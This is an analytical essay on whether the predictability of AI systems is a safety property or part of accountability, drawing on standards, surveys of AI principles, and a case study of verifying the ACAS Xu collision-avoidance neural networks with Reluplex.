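# Predictability of AI systems: a safety property or part of accountability?

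## What it means to predict an AI system, and what it means to answer for one

The predictability of an AI system is how well a given person, using what they know, can say in advance what the system will do. Demands for predictability appear in lists of AI principles, engineering standards, liability law and negotiations over autonomous weapons. Some of these documents place it under safety and security, because a machine that nobody can predict may hurt someone. Others place it under transparency or accountability, out of concern that nobody will be able to explain or answer for what the machine did.

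Safety means freedom from unacceptable risk of unintended harm, and security means resistance to people who try to misuse, alter or exploit a system. Both describe systems in use. Accountability is a relation between people or organisations in which one party must explain and justify conduct to others, who can question it, judge it and impose consequences. It is therefore not obvious how predictability, a property of a machine, could be part of accountability.

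### Predictable for whom?

The international standard ISO/IEC 22989, *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), defines predictability among its terms on trustworthiness, separately from reliability and explainability. A working page from the committee behind the standard, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *What is Trustworthiness characteristics matrix?*, reproduces the definition of predictability as a property of an AI system that "enables reliable assumptions by stakeholders" about the output.

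The AI committee's wording comes from privacy engineering. *Predictability*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses nearly the same phrase, but applies it to personal information and its processing, and has "individuals, owners, and operators" where the committee wrote "stakeholders". The privacy version was meant to ensure that someone who hands over an address, for example, can tell what will happen to it.

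The standard's list of stakeholder roles includes a system's provider, producer, customers and partners, its subjects (those whom the system affects), and the relevant authorities. These parties know different things about the system. If a bank uses a fraud filter, the developer knows from testing that it wrongly blocks 3 payments in every 1,000. The clerk at the branch has noticed that large transfers to new foreign accounts tend to get stuck. The customer whose rent payment bounces did not know that the filter existed. A fraudster who has sent a few hundred small test payments may know better than any of them where the threshold lies. Attackers are not on the standard's list, and a filter that they can predict is a security problem, so more predictability is not always better.

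Whether a system is predictable therefore depends partly on what the person predicting it knows. *Predictable artificial intelligence* (Zhou, Casares and colleagues, 2026) treats predictability as dependent on the problem, the system, the outcome that someone wants to foresee, and the available predictors, who may lack information or computing power. Some outcomes are much easier to predict than others. A passenger in a self-driving car needs to know only whether it will get her there safely, which is easier to predict than every turn and touch of the brakes.

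*Artificial Intelligence for National Security* (Taddeo, Ziosi and colleagues, 2022) defines predictability as the degree to which one can say, when an AI system is deployed, what it will do. It also treats correct results as part of the problem, since a system can work exactly as its designers intended and still produce a formally correct outcome that nobody wanted or foresaw.

### Determinism, reliability and explanation

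A system is deterministic if the same input and internal state always give the same output, whether or not anyone can predict it. For example, the hash function SHA-256, which programmers use to fingerprint files, turns any file into a string of 64 characters. The same file always gives the same string, but changing one comma in the file gives an entirely different one. The only known way to find out what string a file will give is to run the function.

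No one can predict the next throw of a fair die, but a gambler who loses on every six knows that the failure rate is exactly one in six. In 95 of every 100 series of 6,000 throws, the losses will fall between about 943 and 1,057. So the die, though random, supports quite precise forecasts of total losses over many throws, while the deterministic device leaves its user guessing about the next output.

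Practitioners often want a kind of predictability that determinism does not guarantee. One participant in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) expected a slight change in the input to produce a slight change in the output. A hash function is deterministic, but a slight change in its input produces a completely different output. *Liability regimes in the age of AI* (2022) points out that AI systems can be unpredictable even when they are "frozen" and no longer learning, although people tend to associate unpredictability with systems that keep learning in use. In recurrent models, the output depends on the internal state as well as the input, so an operator who sees only the input lacks some of the information needed to predict the output.

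If a system is deterministic, an investigator who has kept the input and the internal state can rerun it and reproduce a failure. This helps a lot after an accident but less beforehand, when nobody knows which input is coming.

ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 defines reliability as consistent intended behaviour and results. *Artificial Intelligence Nomenclature Identified From Delphi Study on Key Issues* (2022) notes that failure can be predictable, so a system can be predictable without being reliable. Zhou and colleagues illustrate this with software that sorts consumer complaints into five departments. One version always picks the right department and another always picks a wrong one. Anyone who knows which version is running can predict with certainty whether the next complaint will reach the right department, even though only the first version is useful.

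Explainability means being able to say why a system did something, usually after the fact. If a delivery robot fails to bring a parcel, an engineer may work out the cause from the logs within the hour, even if no one could have anticipated the failure that morning. People can also predict behaviour they can't explain. A nurse may know that a monitor raises a false alarm whenever the patient coughs, without knowing why.

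### Case, rate and class

Forecasts about a system come at different levels, and much of the disagreement over predictability goes away once people say which level they mean. The terms below are not standard in the literature.

*Case-level* prediction is foreseeing what a system does on one input. *Rate-level* prediction is foreseeing how often it fails. *Class-level* prediction is foreseeing what kinds of failure can occur at all. Nobody can predict a single roll of a die, but everybody knows how often each face comes up and that only six results are possible. Someone who cannot run the hash function is in much the same position. They cannot predict the next string, but they can expect about one string in sixteen to begin with a 7 and every string to have 64 characters.

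Zhou and colleagues describe six imaginary self-driving cars that perform equally well on average, at 62.5%. The first car's success depends almost entirely on how winding the road is, so a passenger with a map can tell which trips to avoid. The second car's success depends on fog. The last two show no pattern that a simple model of road and weather could capture. A careful owner could use the first two safely but would be gambling with the last two, a difference that the average does not show.

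Office software raises the same difficulty. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* describes the "8 out of 10 correct" problem, in which most outputs are right but the user has no reliable way to tell which ones are wrong. If two of ten contract summaries are wrong, a lawyer has to check all ten and may lose the time the software saved. One participant, who works on modernising company systems, did not trust AI at all and relied instead on human validation, risk assessment and quality gates. That approach is reasonable when the error rate is known but the individual errors are not, provided the checks catch those errors.

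Class-level prediction is in some ways the hardest kind, because someone has to think of failures that have not happened. Taddeo and colleagues argue that a system passes through so many stages of design, development and deployment that no one can account for every source of error or every behaviour that might emerge. If they are right, a measured failure rate is only as reliable as the assumption that future failures will resemble past ones.

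Safety engineers gather evidence for assurance, which is justified confidence that a system meets its safety requirements. They may present it in a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The argument has to rely heavily on rates and classes, since engineers cannot examine every input the system will meet.

### Actor, forum, account, consequences

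The scheme for accountability that best fits this subject was developed by Mark Bovens, a professor of public administration at Utrecht, to study the European Union rather than AI. Bovens wanted to know whether the EU has the accountability deficits its critics allege, but found that people used the word loosely for all sorts of good intentions. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), he therefore narrows it to a social relation between an actor and a forum. The actor, a person or an organisation, is obliged to explain and justify its conduct. The forum, such as a parliament, a court, an auditor or a professional tribunal, can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may then face consequences.

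Suppose the bank's customer takes her bounced rent payment to an ombudsman. The bank is the actor and the ombudsman is the forum. The bank has to explain what the filter did, who chose the threshold, and why staff took two days to release the money. The ombudsman can ask further questions and can find against the bank. Bovens writes of "consequences" rather than "sanctions" because many ombudsmen have no formal power to punish. But he insists that consequences must be possible, since otherwise the bank would only be supplying information. For the same reason, he denies that transparency amounts to accountability, because a bank could publish every detail of its filter without having to face anyone entitled to an answer.

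The core of the relation is answerability, which means being open to a legitimate demand for reasons. The fraud filter is not answerable. *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance* (Lechterman, 2021) reports a contrary view from the philosophers Luciano Floridi and J.W. Sanders, who hold that an AI system can be accountable without being responsible, because people can sanction it by modifying or deleting it. This stretches the word "accountable" too far. Deleting a filter gives the customer no reasons, and it is hard to see how it differs from repairing a faulty boiler.

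The standards committee's 2020 technical report defined accountability as a property that lets people trace actions to a single entity, which a good log file could provide. Its 2022 standard instead tied accountability to an allocated responsibility, and added that one person or entity is accountable to another for something, by particular means and according to particular criteria.

We need to specify to whom an actor is accountable, just as we need to specify for whom a system is predictable. Lechterman cites a finding that the World Bank is remarkably accountable to the governments that authorise it but remarkably unaccountable to the people its decisions affect. The maker of an AI system could likewise answer fully to its corporate client and not at all to the client's customers. It can also be unclear who the actor is. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands, because so many people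 contribute to a decision in a large organisation that outsiders cannot tell whose conduct it was. One common response is to hold the organisation as a whole to account and let it deal with its own staff.

*An Interactionist View of Accountability* says that accountability "basically takes place ex post", after the conduct in question. Bovens agrees but adds that officials who expect hard questions change their plans in advance, so accountability also prevents some of the conduct it would otherwise examine.

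### Responsibility, liability and what a person could have known

Moral responsibility makes it fitting to praise or blame someone for what happened. Liability is the legal responsibility to compensate for harm or suffer a penalty. The two often coincide, but under strict liability a manufacturer pays for the damage that a defective product causes even if nobody there was careless. An engineer who ignores a warning and by luck causes no harm deserves blame but owes no compensation. People can also be accountable without being to blame. Lechterman cites the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, who holds that people may have to answer for what a subordinate, a pet or a technological artefact has done, even when they are not responsible for it.

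Following Aristotle, philosophers have traditionally set two conditions on moral responsibility. The control condition requires that a person could have influenced what happened, even if only by leaving a machine switched off. The knowledge condition requires that they knew what they were doing and what could come of it, or were at fault for not knowing. Some philosophers argue that machines that learn undermine both conditions and so create a responsibility gap, in which a machine causes harm but no person can fairly be held responsible.

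Predictability bears on the knowledge condition, but meeting that condition doesn't require being able to predict the particular outcome. A trustee who stakes a client's savings on the throw of a die cannot predict the throw, but he is still to blame because he knew what kind of loss could follow and roughly how likely it was. Legal foreseeability works in a similar way, since it depends on whether a reasonable person in the actor's position would have expected this kind of harm. Zhou and colleagues propose a stricter test for AI, under which harm counts as predictable if any available and conceivable diligent method would have predicted it, regardless of what the designers foresaw. Their test would require companies to look for ways to predict harm, whereas the reasonable-person test mostly requires paying attention.

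### One word and perhaps two requirements

Safety work concerns future harm, while accountability largely concerns past conduct. Writers on trustworthy AI do not always separate the two. In *Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI*, Kowald, Scher and colleagues (2024) group accountability and robustness under the principle of preventing harm, and they do not include predictability among their six requirements.

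"Predictable" may therefore name two requirements, and evidence that meets one does not necessarily meet the other. The bank's figure of 3 wrongly blocked payments in 1,000 might satisfy an engineer deciding whether to switch on the filter, but the customer cannot learn from it why her rent payment failed. The bank could also give her a full explanation and pay her costs even if it could never have predicted that her payment would fail.

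If predictability is a safety property, the developer has to produce evidence that the system is predictable before anyone uses it, and should not release it without that evidence. If predictability is part of accountability, whoever put the system to use has to produce the evidence when a court, a regulator or an injured person asks for it, usually after the harm has been done.

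## Where lists of AI principles put predictability

From about 2016, governments, companies, universities and campaign groups published dozens of lists of principles for AI. Most are short, and few define their terms. Researchers who wanted to compare the lists had to sort their contents into categories, and two groups of researchers put "predictable" in different ones.

### Two surveys, two placements

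In *Principled Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Jessica Fjeld, Nele Achten and colleagues compared 36 of these documents for Harvard's Berkman Klein Center. They read each document, assigned its demands to categories by hand, and arrived at eight themes. Predictability is one of four principles under the theme "Safety and Security". It appears in four of the documents (11%), compared with 61% for safety and 67% for security.

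Their reason for the placement concerns security more than accidents. As they read the documents, predictability helps to show that no outsider has compromised a system. They also remark that accountability measures are guarantors of safety, which is plausible because a company that expects to answer for an accident has a reason to test its product first. But the remark makes accountability a means to safety, and it doesn't settle whether predictability serves safety or accountability.

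Two years earlier, Zeng, Lu and Huangfu (2018) had instead put "predictable" under Transparency in *Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles*. They collected 27 proposals, 13 from academia and non-profit groups, 4 from governments and 10 from industry, and chose keywords for ten topics. The keywords for Transparency also included "explainable", "intelligible", "audit", "trace" and "opaque". Safety had keywords such as "validation", "verification" and "human control", while Accountability had only "accountability" and "responsibility".

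Zeng and colleagues then expanded their keyword lists with a program, word2vec, which represents each word as a list of numbers so that words used in similar contexts get similar numbers. For each keyword, they ranked other words by similarity and cut the list at the first one whose meaning had clearly drifted. They counted a proposal as covering a topic if any word on that topic's expanded list occurred anywhere in the proposal. A proposal that asked only for predictable brakes would therefore have counted as covering transparency.

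Zeng and colleagues assigned "predictable" to Transparency before they began counting, so nothing in the 27 texts could have moved it to Safety. Hand coding is better here because a human reader can see what a sentence is about. But the reader still has to choose a theme, even when the document gives two reasons for the same demand.

The choice of keywords also affects what a survey finds. Zeng and colleagues report that governments mention accountability significantly less than academia does, but that result is fragile because it is based on only four government documents and two keywords. If they had also counted "audit" and "trace" towards accountability, as they reasonably could have, the difference might have shrunk or disappeared.

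A larger survey would not settle whether drafters were worried about accidents or about people who cannot contest a decision. If 30 of the 36 documents in the Harvard study had mentioned predictability, we would know only that the demand was popular. Drafters also read one another's lists, so 30 mentions would not be 30 independent opinions.

Zeng and colleagues saw a similar ambiguity in "transparency", which people may want for fairness or for safety. They credit the Asilomar principles, which the Future of Life Institute published in 2017, with separating "Judicial Transparency" from "Failure Transparency". Most other lists cover only one kind or mix the two.

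### What the original documents ask for

Fjeld and colleagues explain predictability by drawing in particular on the EU expert group's guidelines, the German AI strategy and the Beijing AI Principles. The word appears in a rather different place in each document.

They take their definition from the EU group, and report that a system is predictable if the outcome of its planning process is consistent with the input. The group presented the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) after a consultation on a draft drew more than 500 comments. The phrase about planning and input comes from a passage on testing and validation, where the group was describing good testing practice, not defining predictability. The passage asks engineers to monitor a model during training and use, and to check that it stays within predictable bounds.

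The phrase would not work well as a definition anyway, because the output of a hash function is perfectly consistent with its input, yet nobody can foresee it. The demand for predictable bounds is more useful, because an engineer can know the limits of what a system will do without knowing each output. This demand is close to class-level prediction and supports the Harvard study's choice of safety as the theme, though it has little to do with outside attackers.

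The German strategy of 2018 comes closer to mentioning attackers. In it, the federal government promised to assess how AI systems can be made "transparent, predictable and verifiable" in order to prevent distortion, discrimination, manipulation and other improper use. The promise appears in a chapter on the regulatory framework and mainly concerns software that makes forecasts or decisions about people, although "manipulation" read alone could refer to hacking. The strategy then says that people need to be able to examine the criteria, objectives and logic behind a decision so that they can challenge discrimination. It also considers new auditing bodies, to which companies might have to disclose how their systems reach decisions. An earlier paragraph in the same chapter covers cybersecurity but does not mention predictability.

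An auditor who can demand disclosure is a forum in Bovens's sense, or at least part of one. The German passage therefore fits accountability better than security. Participants in the public consultation on the strategy had also asked for predictability, and the government counted this among their most important requests.

The Beijing AI Principles, which a group of Chinese research institutions and companies issued in May 2019, include a request that developers improve a system's "transparency, explainability, and predictability". This request is part of the principle "Be Ethical", which also covers fairness and making systems more traceable, auditable and accountable. Predictability is therefore listed apart from robustness, reliability and the safety of the system and its surroundings, which come under a separate principle on controlling risks.

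Only the EU passage clearly treats predictability as a safety matter, and none of the three passages explicitly makes the argument about outsiders.

### Whether predictable behaviour reveals tampering

The argument is worth considering even if it is Fjeld and colleagues' own interpretation of their sources. An operator who knows how a system normally behaves can notice when it starts to behave differently. If the bank's fraud filter has wrongly blocked 3 payments in 1,000 for two years and wrongly blocks 30 in 1,000 this week, someone should find out why. To notice the change, the bank needs only a forecast of the rate and an employee who monitors the actual rate.

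The cause may be innocent, because customers who travel abroad in August make unusual payments and the filter may block more of them. But a careful attacker would avoid changing the rate. Suppose a fraudster has bribed a programmer to let through every payment with a certain reference number. The filter treats all other payments as before, and the monthly figures look normal. To catch the fraudster from the filter's behaviour, the bank would have to know what the filter should have done with his payments, which is a case-level question.

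The bank can also run a simpler check by computing the SHA-256 fingerprint of the program's files on the day it approves the filter and repeating the calculation every morning. If someone has changed even one character, the fingerprints will differ. The check needs only determinism, since nobody has to predict the fingerprint of a new file.

Fingerprints do not stop a fraudster who leaves the files alone and keeps his payments just below the threshold. A predictable filter helps him, which is why some defenders randomise their behaviour. The security argument is a good reason to monitor systems and record their normal behaviour, but it gives little support for treating predictability in general as a branch of security.

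### Frameworks that leave the word out

The best-known frameworks have no separate entry for predictability. In a draft taxonomy of AI risk, NIST (2021) compared the OECD's principles with the EU group's seven requirements. Both lists have separate headings for transparency, for robustness and safety, and for accountability, but not for predictability. NIST's 2023 AI Risk Management Framework names seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, and predictability is not among them. The closest is "valid and reliable", and some researchers treat predictability as part of reliability.

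The OECD's treatment of traceability, a requirement related to predictability, shows how easily such requirements can move between headings. Traceability means keeping records of a system's data, processes and decisions so that someone can later analyse what it did. The OECD put it under robustness, security and safety in 2019, then moved it to accountability when it revised its principles in 2024, with almost the same wording. Either heading was defensible, because records help engineers to repair a system and investigators to question its owner.

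China's national expert committee on AI governance made the OECD's earlier choice. In DigiChina's *Translation* (2019), transparency, explainability and traceability come under "Secure/safe and controllable" (Chinese uses one word for safety and security). Accountability comes under "Shared responsibility", where the committee asks for a mechanism that makes clear what developers, users and beneficiaries are each responsible for. The committee does not name predictability, but if it regards transparency as part of safety, predictability could belong with transparency and still be part of safety.

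Where a list puts predictability also depends on how it defines the term. The chip designer Arm discusses predictability under controllability, which it counts as an aspect of safety. Arm takes predictability to mean that outcomes are as intended. By that definition, an unpredictable system does things its makers did not intend, so predictability belongs to safety almost automatically. By the broader definition of Taddeo and colleagues, the complaints software that always picks a wrong department is predictable, but an operator would need some further reason to call it safe.

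Readers who meet the term in a reference work may not notice that predictability can be placed under either safety or accountability. An undated glossary entry from the Rutgers AI Ethics Lab follows the Harvard study's reading and cites the same three documents. It turns the EU group's remark on testing into a requirement that a system reliably produce outcomes in line with its design and data. The entry ends by connecting predictability with accountability, security and transparency. These connections may well be true, but the entry gives no guidance on who has to produce evidence of predictability, or when.

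### The argument from precedent

The lists rarely argue for predictability, but Bostrom and Yudkowsky (2014) do in *The ethics of artificial intelligence*. Nick Bostrom is a philosopher who was then at Oxford, and Eliezer Yudkowsky is a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They start from the idea that an algorithm that takes over a social task from people also takes on its social requirements. They see no new ethical problem in designing a robot arm that does not crush passers-by, and nobody expects a flame-retardant sofa to give reasons. But when a program decides who gets a loan, it does work that we already expect people to do in certain ways.

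One of these expectations comes from law. Under the principle of *stare decisis*, judges follow earlier rulings whenever they can. Bostrom and Yudkowsky note that an engineer may find this baffling, since it binds future decisions to past ones even when someone has found a better method. They answer that the law has to be predictable, even if it doesn't produce the best result in every case, so that two companies can sign a contract knowing how a court would enforce it and citizens can arrange their lives around the rules. They conclude that algorithms that take over social functions should also be "predictable to those they govern".

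The last words specify whom the system should be predictable for. A woman deciding whether to give up her lease and buy a flat has to be able to tell roughly what income and savings will get her a mortgage. It is not enough that a safety engineer knows the loan program makes few errors, or that a developer can reproduce every decision from the logs. If the bank retrains the program overnight and the threshold changes, she is like someone whose case is heard the day after a court has quietly abandoned its precedents.

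Precedent helps to hold judges to account, so this could be read as an argument for accountability. A judge who departs from earlier rulings has to explain why, and a higher court can overturn the decision. Without a known rule, the losing side would find it harder to say what the judge did wrong. The mortgage applicant can likewise complain much more effectively if she can point to a rule that the bank applied last month and ignored this month.

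But an institution can have either predictability or accountability without the other. A housing office could publish a points table, apply it mechanically and allow no appeals. Every applicant could work out the result in advance, but no official would ever have to justify the table or the way a clerk applied it. In another office, officials could give full written reasons and face an independent tribunal, but judge each family without regard to earlier cases. Those officials would be accountable, but families still could not plan, so only the first office would provide the benefit that Bostrom and Yudkowsky describe.

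That benefit belongs to the rule of law, the idea that those in power should govern through general rules that people can know in advance and that officials actually follow. The chapter's list of criteria supports this view, since it names predictability separately from responsibility, transparency, auditability and incorruptibility. The OECD's principles already have a place for this kind of predictability, because they include the rule of law among the human values that AI should respect.

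The argument has limits. Precedent is no reason to want the robot arm to be predictable, since the arm governs nobody, but the risk of injury is. Predictable rules can also be unjust. Bostrom and Yudkowsky describe a bank whose lending program is not given an applicant's race but still turns down black applicants, possibly because it uses their addresses. Once the pattern was known, a black applicant could predict her refusal, but she would need an auditor to find the cause and someone with the power to correct it. The German government's hope that predictable systems will prevent discrimination is therefore too optimistic unless auditors and complaints procedures come with them.

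### Four claims for the cases to test

The case for treating predictability as a safety property is that nobody should expose people to a machine without being able to say beforehand how often and in what ways it will fail, since explaining an injury afterwards does not undo it. This requires engineers to make a well-founded prediction about harm, but not to foresee everything the machine will do. Bostrom and Yudkowsky give the example of Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov. Its programmers could not predict its moves, but they had good grounds to expect that the moves would lead towards a win. Similarly, Bostrom and Yudkowsky expect that even if the programmers of a general AI do everything right, they may be able to predict that it will act safely but not what it will do. They compare the programmer to an engineer who has no idea how his aeroplane will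 fly but insists that it is very safe, and they admit that such assurances need some test to separate them from wishful thinking.

The case for listing predictability under transparency is that information about a system is of little use to the people who rely on it unless it helps them anticipate what the system will do. If a passenger reads a full technical description of a driverless car and still cannot tell whether it will cope with fog, she has not learned what she needed.

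The argument for placing predictability under accountability rests on the knowledge condition, which says that people are responsible only for what they could have foreseen. If a company uses a machine whose behavior nobody can foresee, the people it harms may have nobody to blame. The argument is much weaker if courts and regulators can hold someone responsible without that foresight.

The rule-of-law argument for predictability applies even when there is no accident and nobody complains. Anyone who uses a machine to exercise power over people owes them decisions they can plan around.

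## A neural network for aircraft collision avoidance

Aviation is the easiest place to test the claim that predictability belongs under safety, because engineers must produce their evidence before an aircraft flies. One of the most closely studied examples is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Every second, it assesses a nearby aircraft, called the intruder, and gives its own aircraft one of five instructions: turn left or right weakly (1.5 degrees per second), turn left or right strongly (3 degrees per second), or carry on because it is "clear of conflict".

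### From one table to 45 networks

ACAS Xu began as a table of scores. Its designers calculated in advance how well each piece of advice would work in millions of situations. A situation consists of the distance to the other aircraft, two angles, two speeds, the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation, and the previous advice. In flight, the system rounds its measurements to the nearest stored situation and gives the advice with the best score.

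The full table filled hundreds of gigabytes. Reducing it by a factor of 180 left 120 million situations with five scores each, which still took more than 2 GB. Modern hardware could easily hold that, but certifying new hardware for aircraft is slow and expensive. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, estimated that a version for older equipment should stay under 120 MB, so they trained a neural network to imitate the table. The network took up only 2.4 MB and gave different advice from the table in about 2% of situations, but it took 50 times as long as looking up the table. They then replaced it with 45 small networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time to loss of separation. The system runs only the network that fits the situation, which is slightly faster than looking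 up the table.

The networks also seemed to be as safe as the table. In 10 million simulated encounters, the aircraft came dangerously close about 1.45 times per 10,000 with the final networks and 1.47 times with the table.

The designers gave up the ability to read the advice off a table. An inspector with the table can find the row for any encounter and see what the system will advise, and a computer can check every row against a rule. Each small network instead calculates its scores from about 11,000 numbers, none of which stands for a situation or a rule. Because the networks are deterministic, an engineer can still find the advice for any single encounter by running a network. But the networks also accept every value between the table's grid points, so nobody can run them on every possible encounter.

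The average error also obscures where the errors occur. In *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026) compared five of the 45 networks with the table, point by point. The networks agreed with the table 92% to 99% of the time where its advice was "clear of conflict", but only 57% to 70% of the time where its advice was to turn. Julian and colleagues had reported 90% to 94% agreement on turns with their single large network, so the method may be capable of better results than these five achieved. Disagreement is also not always dangerous, since a weak left turn in place of a strong one counts as an error. Even so, the good collision rate is of little help in predicting what a network will advise in a particular emergency.

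### Proof by searching for a counterexample

Simulations can cover millions of encounters and still miss a dangerous one, so Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) wrote Reluplex, a program that can prove that a property holds for every input in a region.

A small example shows how this is possible. Let *x* be any number between 0 and 1, and let

*y* = max(0, 2*x* − 1) + max(0, 1 − *x*).

Each "max" works like one neuron in an ACAS Xu network. It passes on a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative number with 0, which engineers call a rectified linear unit, or ReLU. Suppose the system is safe as long as *y* stays below 1.5.

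We could try a thousand values of *x* and never see *y* rise above 1, but we still wouldn't know for certain what happens at the values in between. We could also find the largest value of each term separately. Each is at most 1, so *y* is at most 2, but this bound is too loose to be useful because it doesn't rule out 1.6. It is loose because the terms reach 1 at different values of *x*, the first only when *x* is 1 and the second only when *x* is 0.

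The first neuron switches on at *x* = 0.5, so we can split the problem there. If *x* is 0.5 or less, the first term is 0 and *y* = 1 − *x*. If *x* is 0.5 or more, *y* = (2*x* − 1) + (1 − *x*) = *x*. In both cases *y* lies between 0.5 and 1, so the system is safe. The second neuron needs no split because 1 − *x* is never negative here.

An ACAS Xu network has 300 such neurons. Each can be on or off, so the number of possible combinations has 91 digits. Reluplex avoids working through most of them. The engineer states a property, and the program searches for an encounter that violates it. It treats the network as a set of linear equations, plus a rule for each neuron that links its input to its output. It starts with values that may break some of these rules and fixes the violations one at a time, using an extension of the simplex method, a standard technique for solving linear problems. If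 a neuron needs fixing five times, the program considers the "on" and "off" cases separately. Each split narrows the range of values the other neurons can take, and Katz and colleagues often found that splitting about 10% of the neurons settled the rest.

If the search succeeds, the engineer gets a specific encounter in which the network violates the property. If every branch ends in a contradiction, no such encounter exists in the region and the property holds. In the worst case, the search still takes far too long.

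### What Reluplex found

Katz and colleagues tested ten properties. Some concerned most of the 45 networks and others only one.

| Property | Networks | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. If the intruder is distant and much slower, "clear of conflict" scores better than a set threshold | 45 | Holds for 41, no result for 4 | 110 hours for the 41 |
| 2. In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | Holds for 1, fails for 35 | 23 hours |
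| 3 and 4. If the intruder is directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" (two versions) | 42 each | Both hold for all | 8 hours and 3.5 hours |
| 5. If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the advice is "strong right" | 1 | Holds | 5 hours |
| 7. If vertical separation is large, the advice is never a strong turn | 1 | No result | Ran out of time |
| 8. If vertical separation is large and the last advice was "weak left", the advice is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Fails | 11 hours |
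| 6, 9 and 10. Advice is consistent in a particular region | 1 each | All hold | 50, 28 and 6 hours |

Proving property 4 took about five minutes per network, while proving property 1 took nearly three hours for each network on which the program finished.

The two failures led to different decisions. The counterexample to property 8 confirmed a fault that had already shown up in simulations, and Katz and colleagues planned to retrain the network. The failure of property 2 turned out to be acceptable, because the networks strongly tend to repeat their previous advice, even when the intruder is far away. The property was wrong, so the networks stayed as they were.

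Katz and colleagues also tested whether the advice stayed the same when the input changed slightly, the kind of predictability that practitioners often want from software. They checked one network on five encounters. For one encounter, they proved in about four hours that no change of up to 0.1 in any input would alter the advice. For another, the program took 24 seconds to find a change of 0.05 or less that altered it.

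These proofs are slightly less certain than mathematical proofs because the program rounds its numbers as it calculates. Katz and colleagues acknowledge that their checks on the rounding errors increase confidence but do not guarantee a correct result. The networks are also tiny by current standards. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) reports that a later comparison of methods for collision avoidance found no tool that could both answer every question and handle large networks.

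### Where a proof fits into certification

In conventional avionics, engineers trace each requirement to the lines of code that implement it and the tests that check it. They also trace each line of code back to a requirement, to find code that has none and may perform an unintended function. *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025) lists predictability and traceability among the demands of certification. Engineers cannot trace requirements this way in a neural network, because no single weight implements the requirement to turn away from an intruder. A Reluplex proof partly restores traceability by connecting a requirement directly to the behaviour of the whole network.

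IEC 61508, the basic international standard for the functional safety of electronic systems, advises against using AI to correct faults above the lowest of its four safety levels. The technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 is more permissive. It divides AI into systems that engineers can assess under existing safety standards, systems that need additional methods, and systems for which no adequate methods exist yet. The ACAS Xu networks probably belong in the second group, and Reluplex is one of the additional methods.

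The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls its approach "learning assurance". A 2021 NASA presentation lists lack of predictability among the main problems that EASA's first guidelines addressed. According to Christensen and colleagues, the approach requires applicants to check the trained model against formal requirements, quantify how well it generalises, and show that it behaves stably throughout its operating conditions, which they cannot do by testing alone.

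The rules are still unfinished. EASA published its first proposal in November 2025, with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI that it presents as a response to the EU's AI Act. Bailey (2025) reported in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* that a second proposal would follow in 2026 and apply the framework to particular areas of aviation. By September 2026, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, comments on the first proposal had closed, but EASA had not answered them or published the second. The first proposal covers systems that assist people or cooperate with them. EASA extended its separate concept paper to advanced automation only in June 2026. That category would probably include a drone that follows its own collision advice without a pilot.

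The industry standard, ARP6983/ED-324, is also late. A joint committee of two standards bodies, SAE International in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe, is writing it. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft until mid-September 2025. Slides for an August 2025 meeting, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave a publication target of June 2026. But EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) still lists the standard as under development, and the working group's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, gives a target of 31 December 2026. The same page describes AI as having "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities", which is wrong for deterministic networks like these.

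A proof is only part of the evidence an aircraft maker needs. AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method from the University of York, helps engineers build the part of a safety case that concerns a learned component. They first define the component's role, then derive its safety requirements, and then address data, training, verification and deployment. At each stage they record their claims, reasoning and evidence.

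For ACAS Xu, the argument might start from the hazard that two aircraft pass within 500 feet of each other at the same height. One requirement would be that the networks never advise "clear of conflict" when an intruder is dead ahead and closing. The training data come from the table, so the engineers have to argue that the table is right. The proofs of properties 3 and 4 and the simulations belong under verification. Under deployment, the engineers have to show that the sensors are accurate enough, that the aircraft turns in time, and that the software on board is the software they tested. A reviewer who accepts the proofs can still reject the safety case because the sensors are poor.

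### How much of safety is predictability?

ACAS Xu gives us good reason to treat predictability as a safety property. To decide whether a hazard is small enough to accept, an engineer needs some upper limit on how badly the system can behave. If a network might turn towards an intruder in circumstances that nobody can specify, the engineer can't know how far apart to keep the aircraft or which flights to forbid. A measured collision rate helps only for encounters like those in the simulation.

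But a proof covers only the property that someone thought to state. Almost all of Reluplex's properties concern a single piece of advice, whereas a collision results from a series of turns. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed the same kind of prototype together with the movement of the aircraft. They made the prototype's task easier by assuming perfect sensors, immediate turns and an intruder that flies straight at a constant speed. They started from every possible near-collision and worked backwards, second by second, to see whether the networks' advice could have led there. The first real counterexamples usually appeared within a minute.

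In one of them, the drone is already moving away from the intruder's path when the system turns it back into that path. Simulations can easily miss such cases. For aircraft at different heights, Bak and Tran found an average of 0.07 unsafe encounters per 1.5 million random ones, or about one in 21 million.

The stated property can also be wrong. Boniol and colleagues checked Reluplex's ten properties on the five original tables, one for each previous advisory, and found that several failed. Property 5, which requires a strong right turn away from an intruder on the left, held in three tables and failed in two. Katz and colleagues proved it for only one network, so the results need not conflict. But either the tables give bad advice in some encounters or the property is not a sensible rule for every encounter, and a solver cannot determine which.

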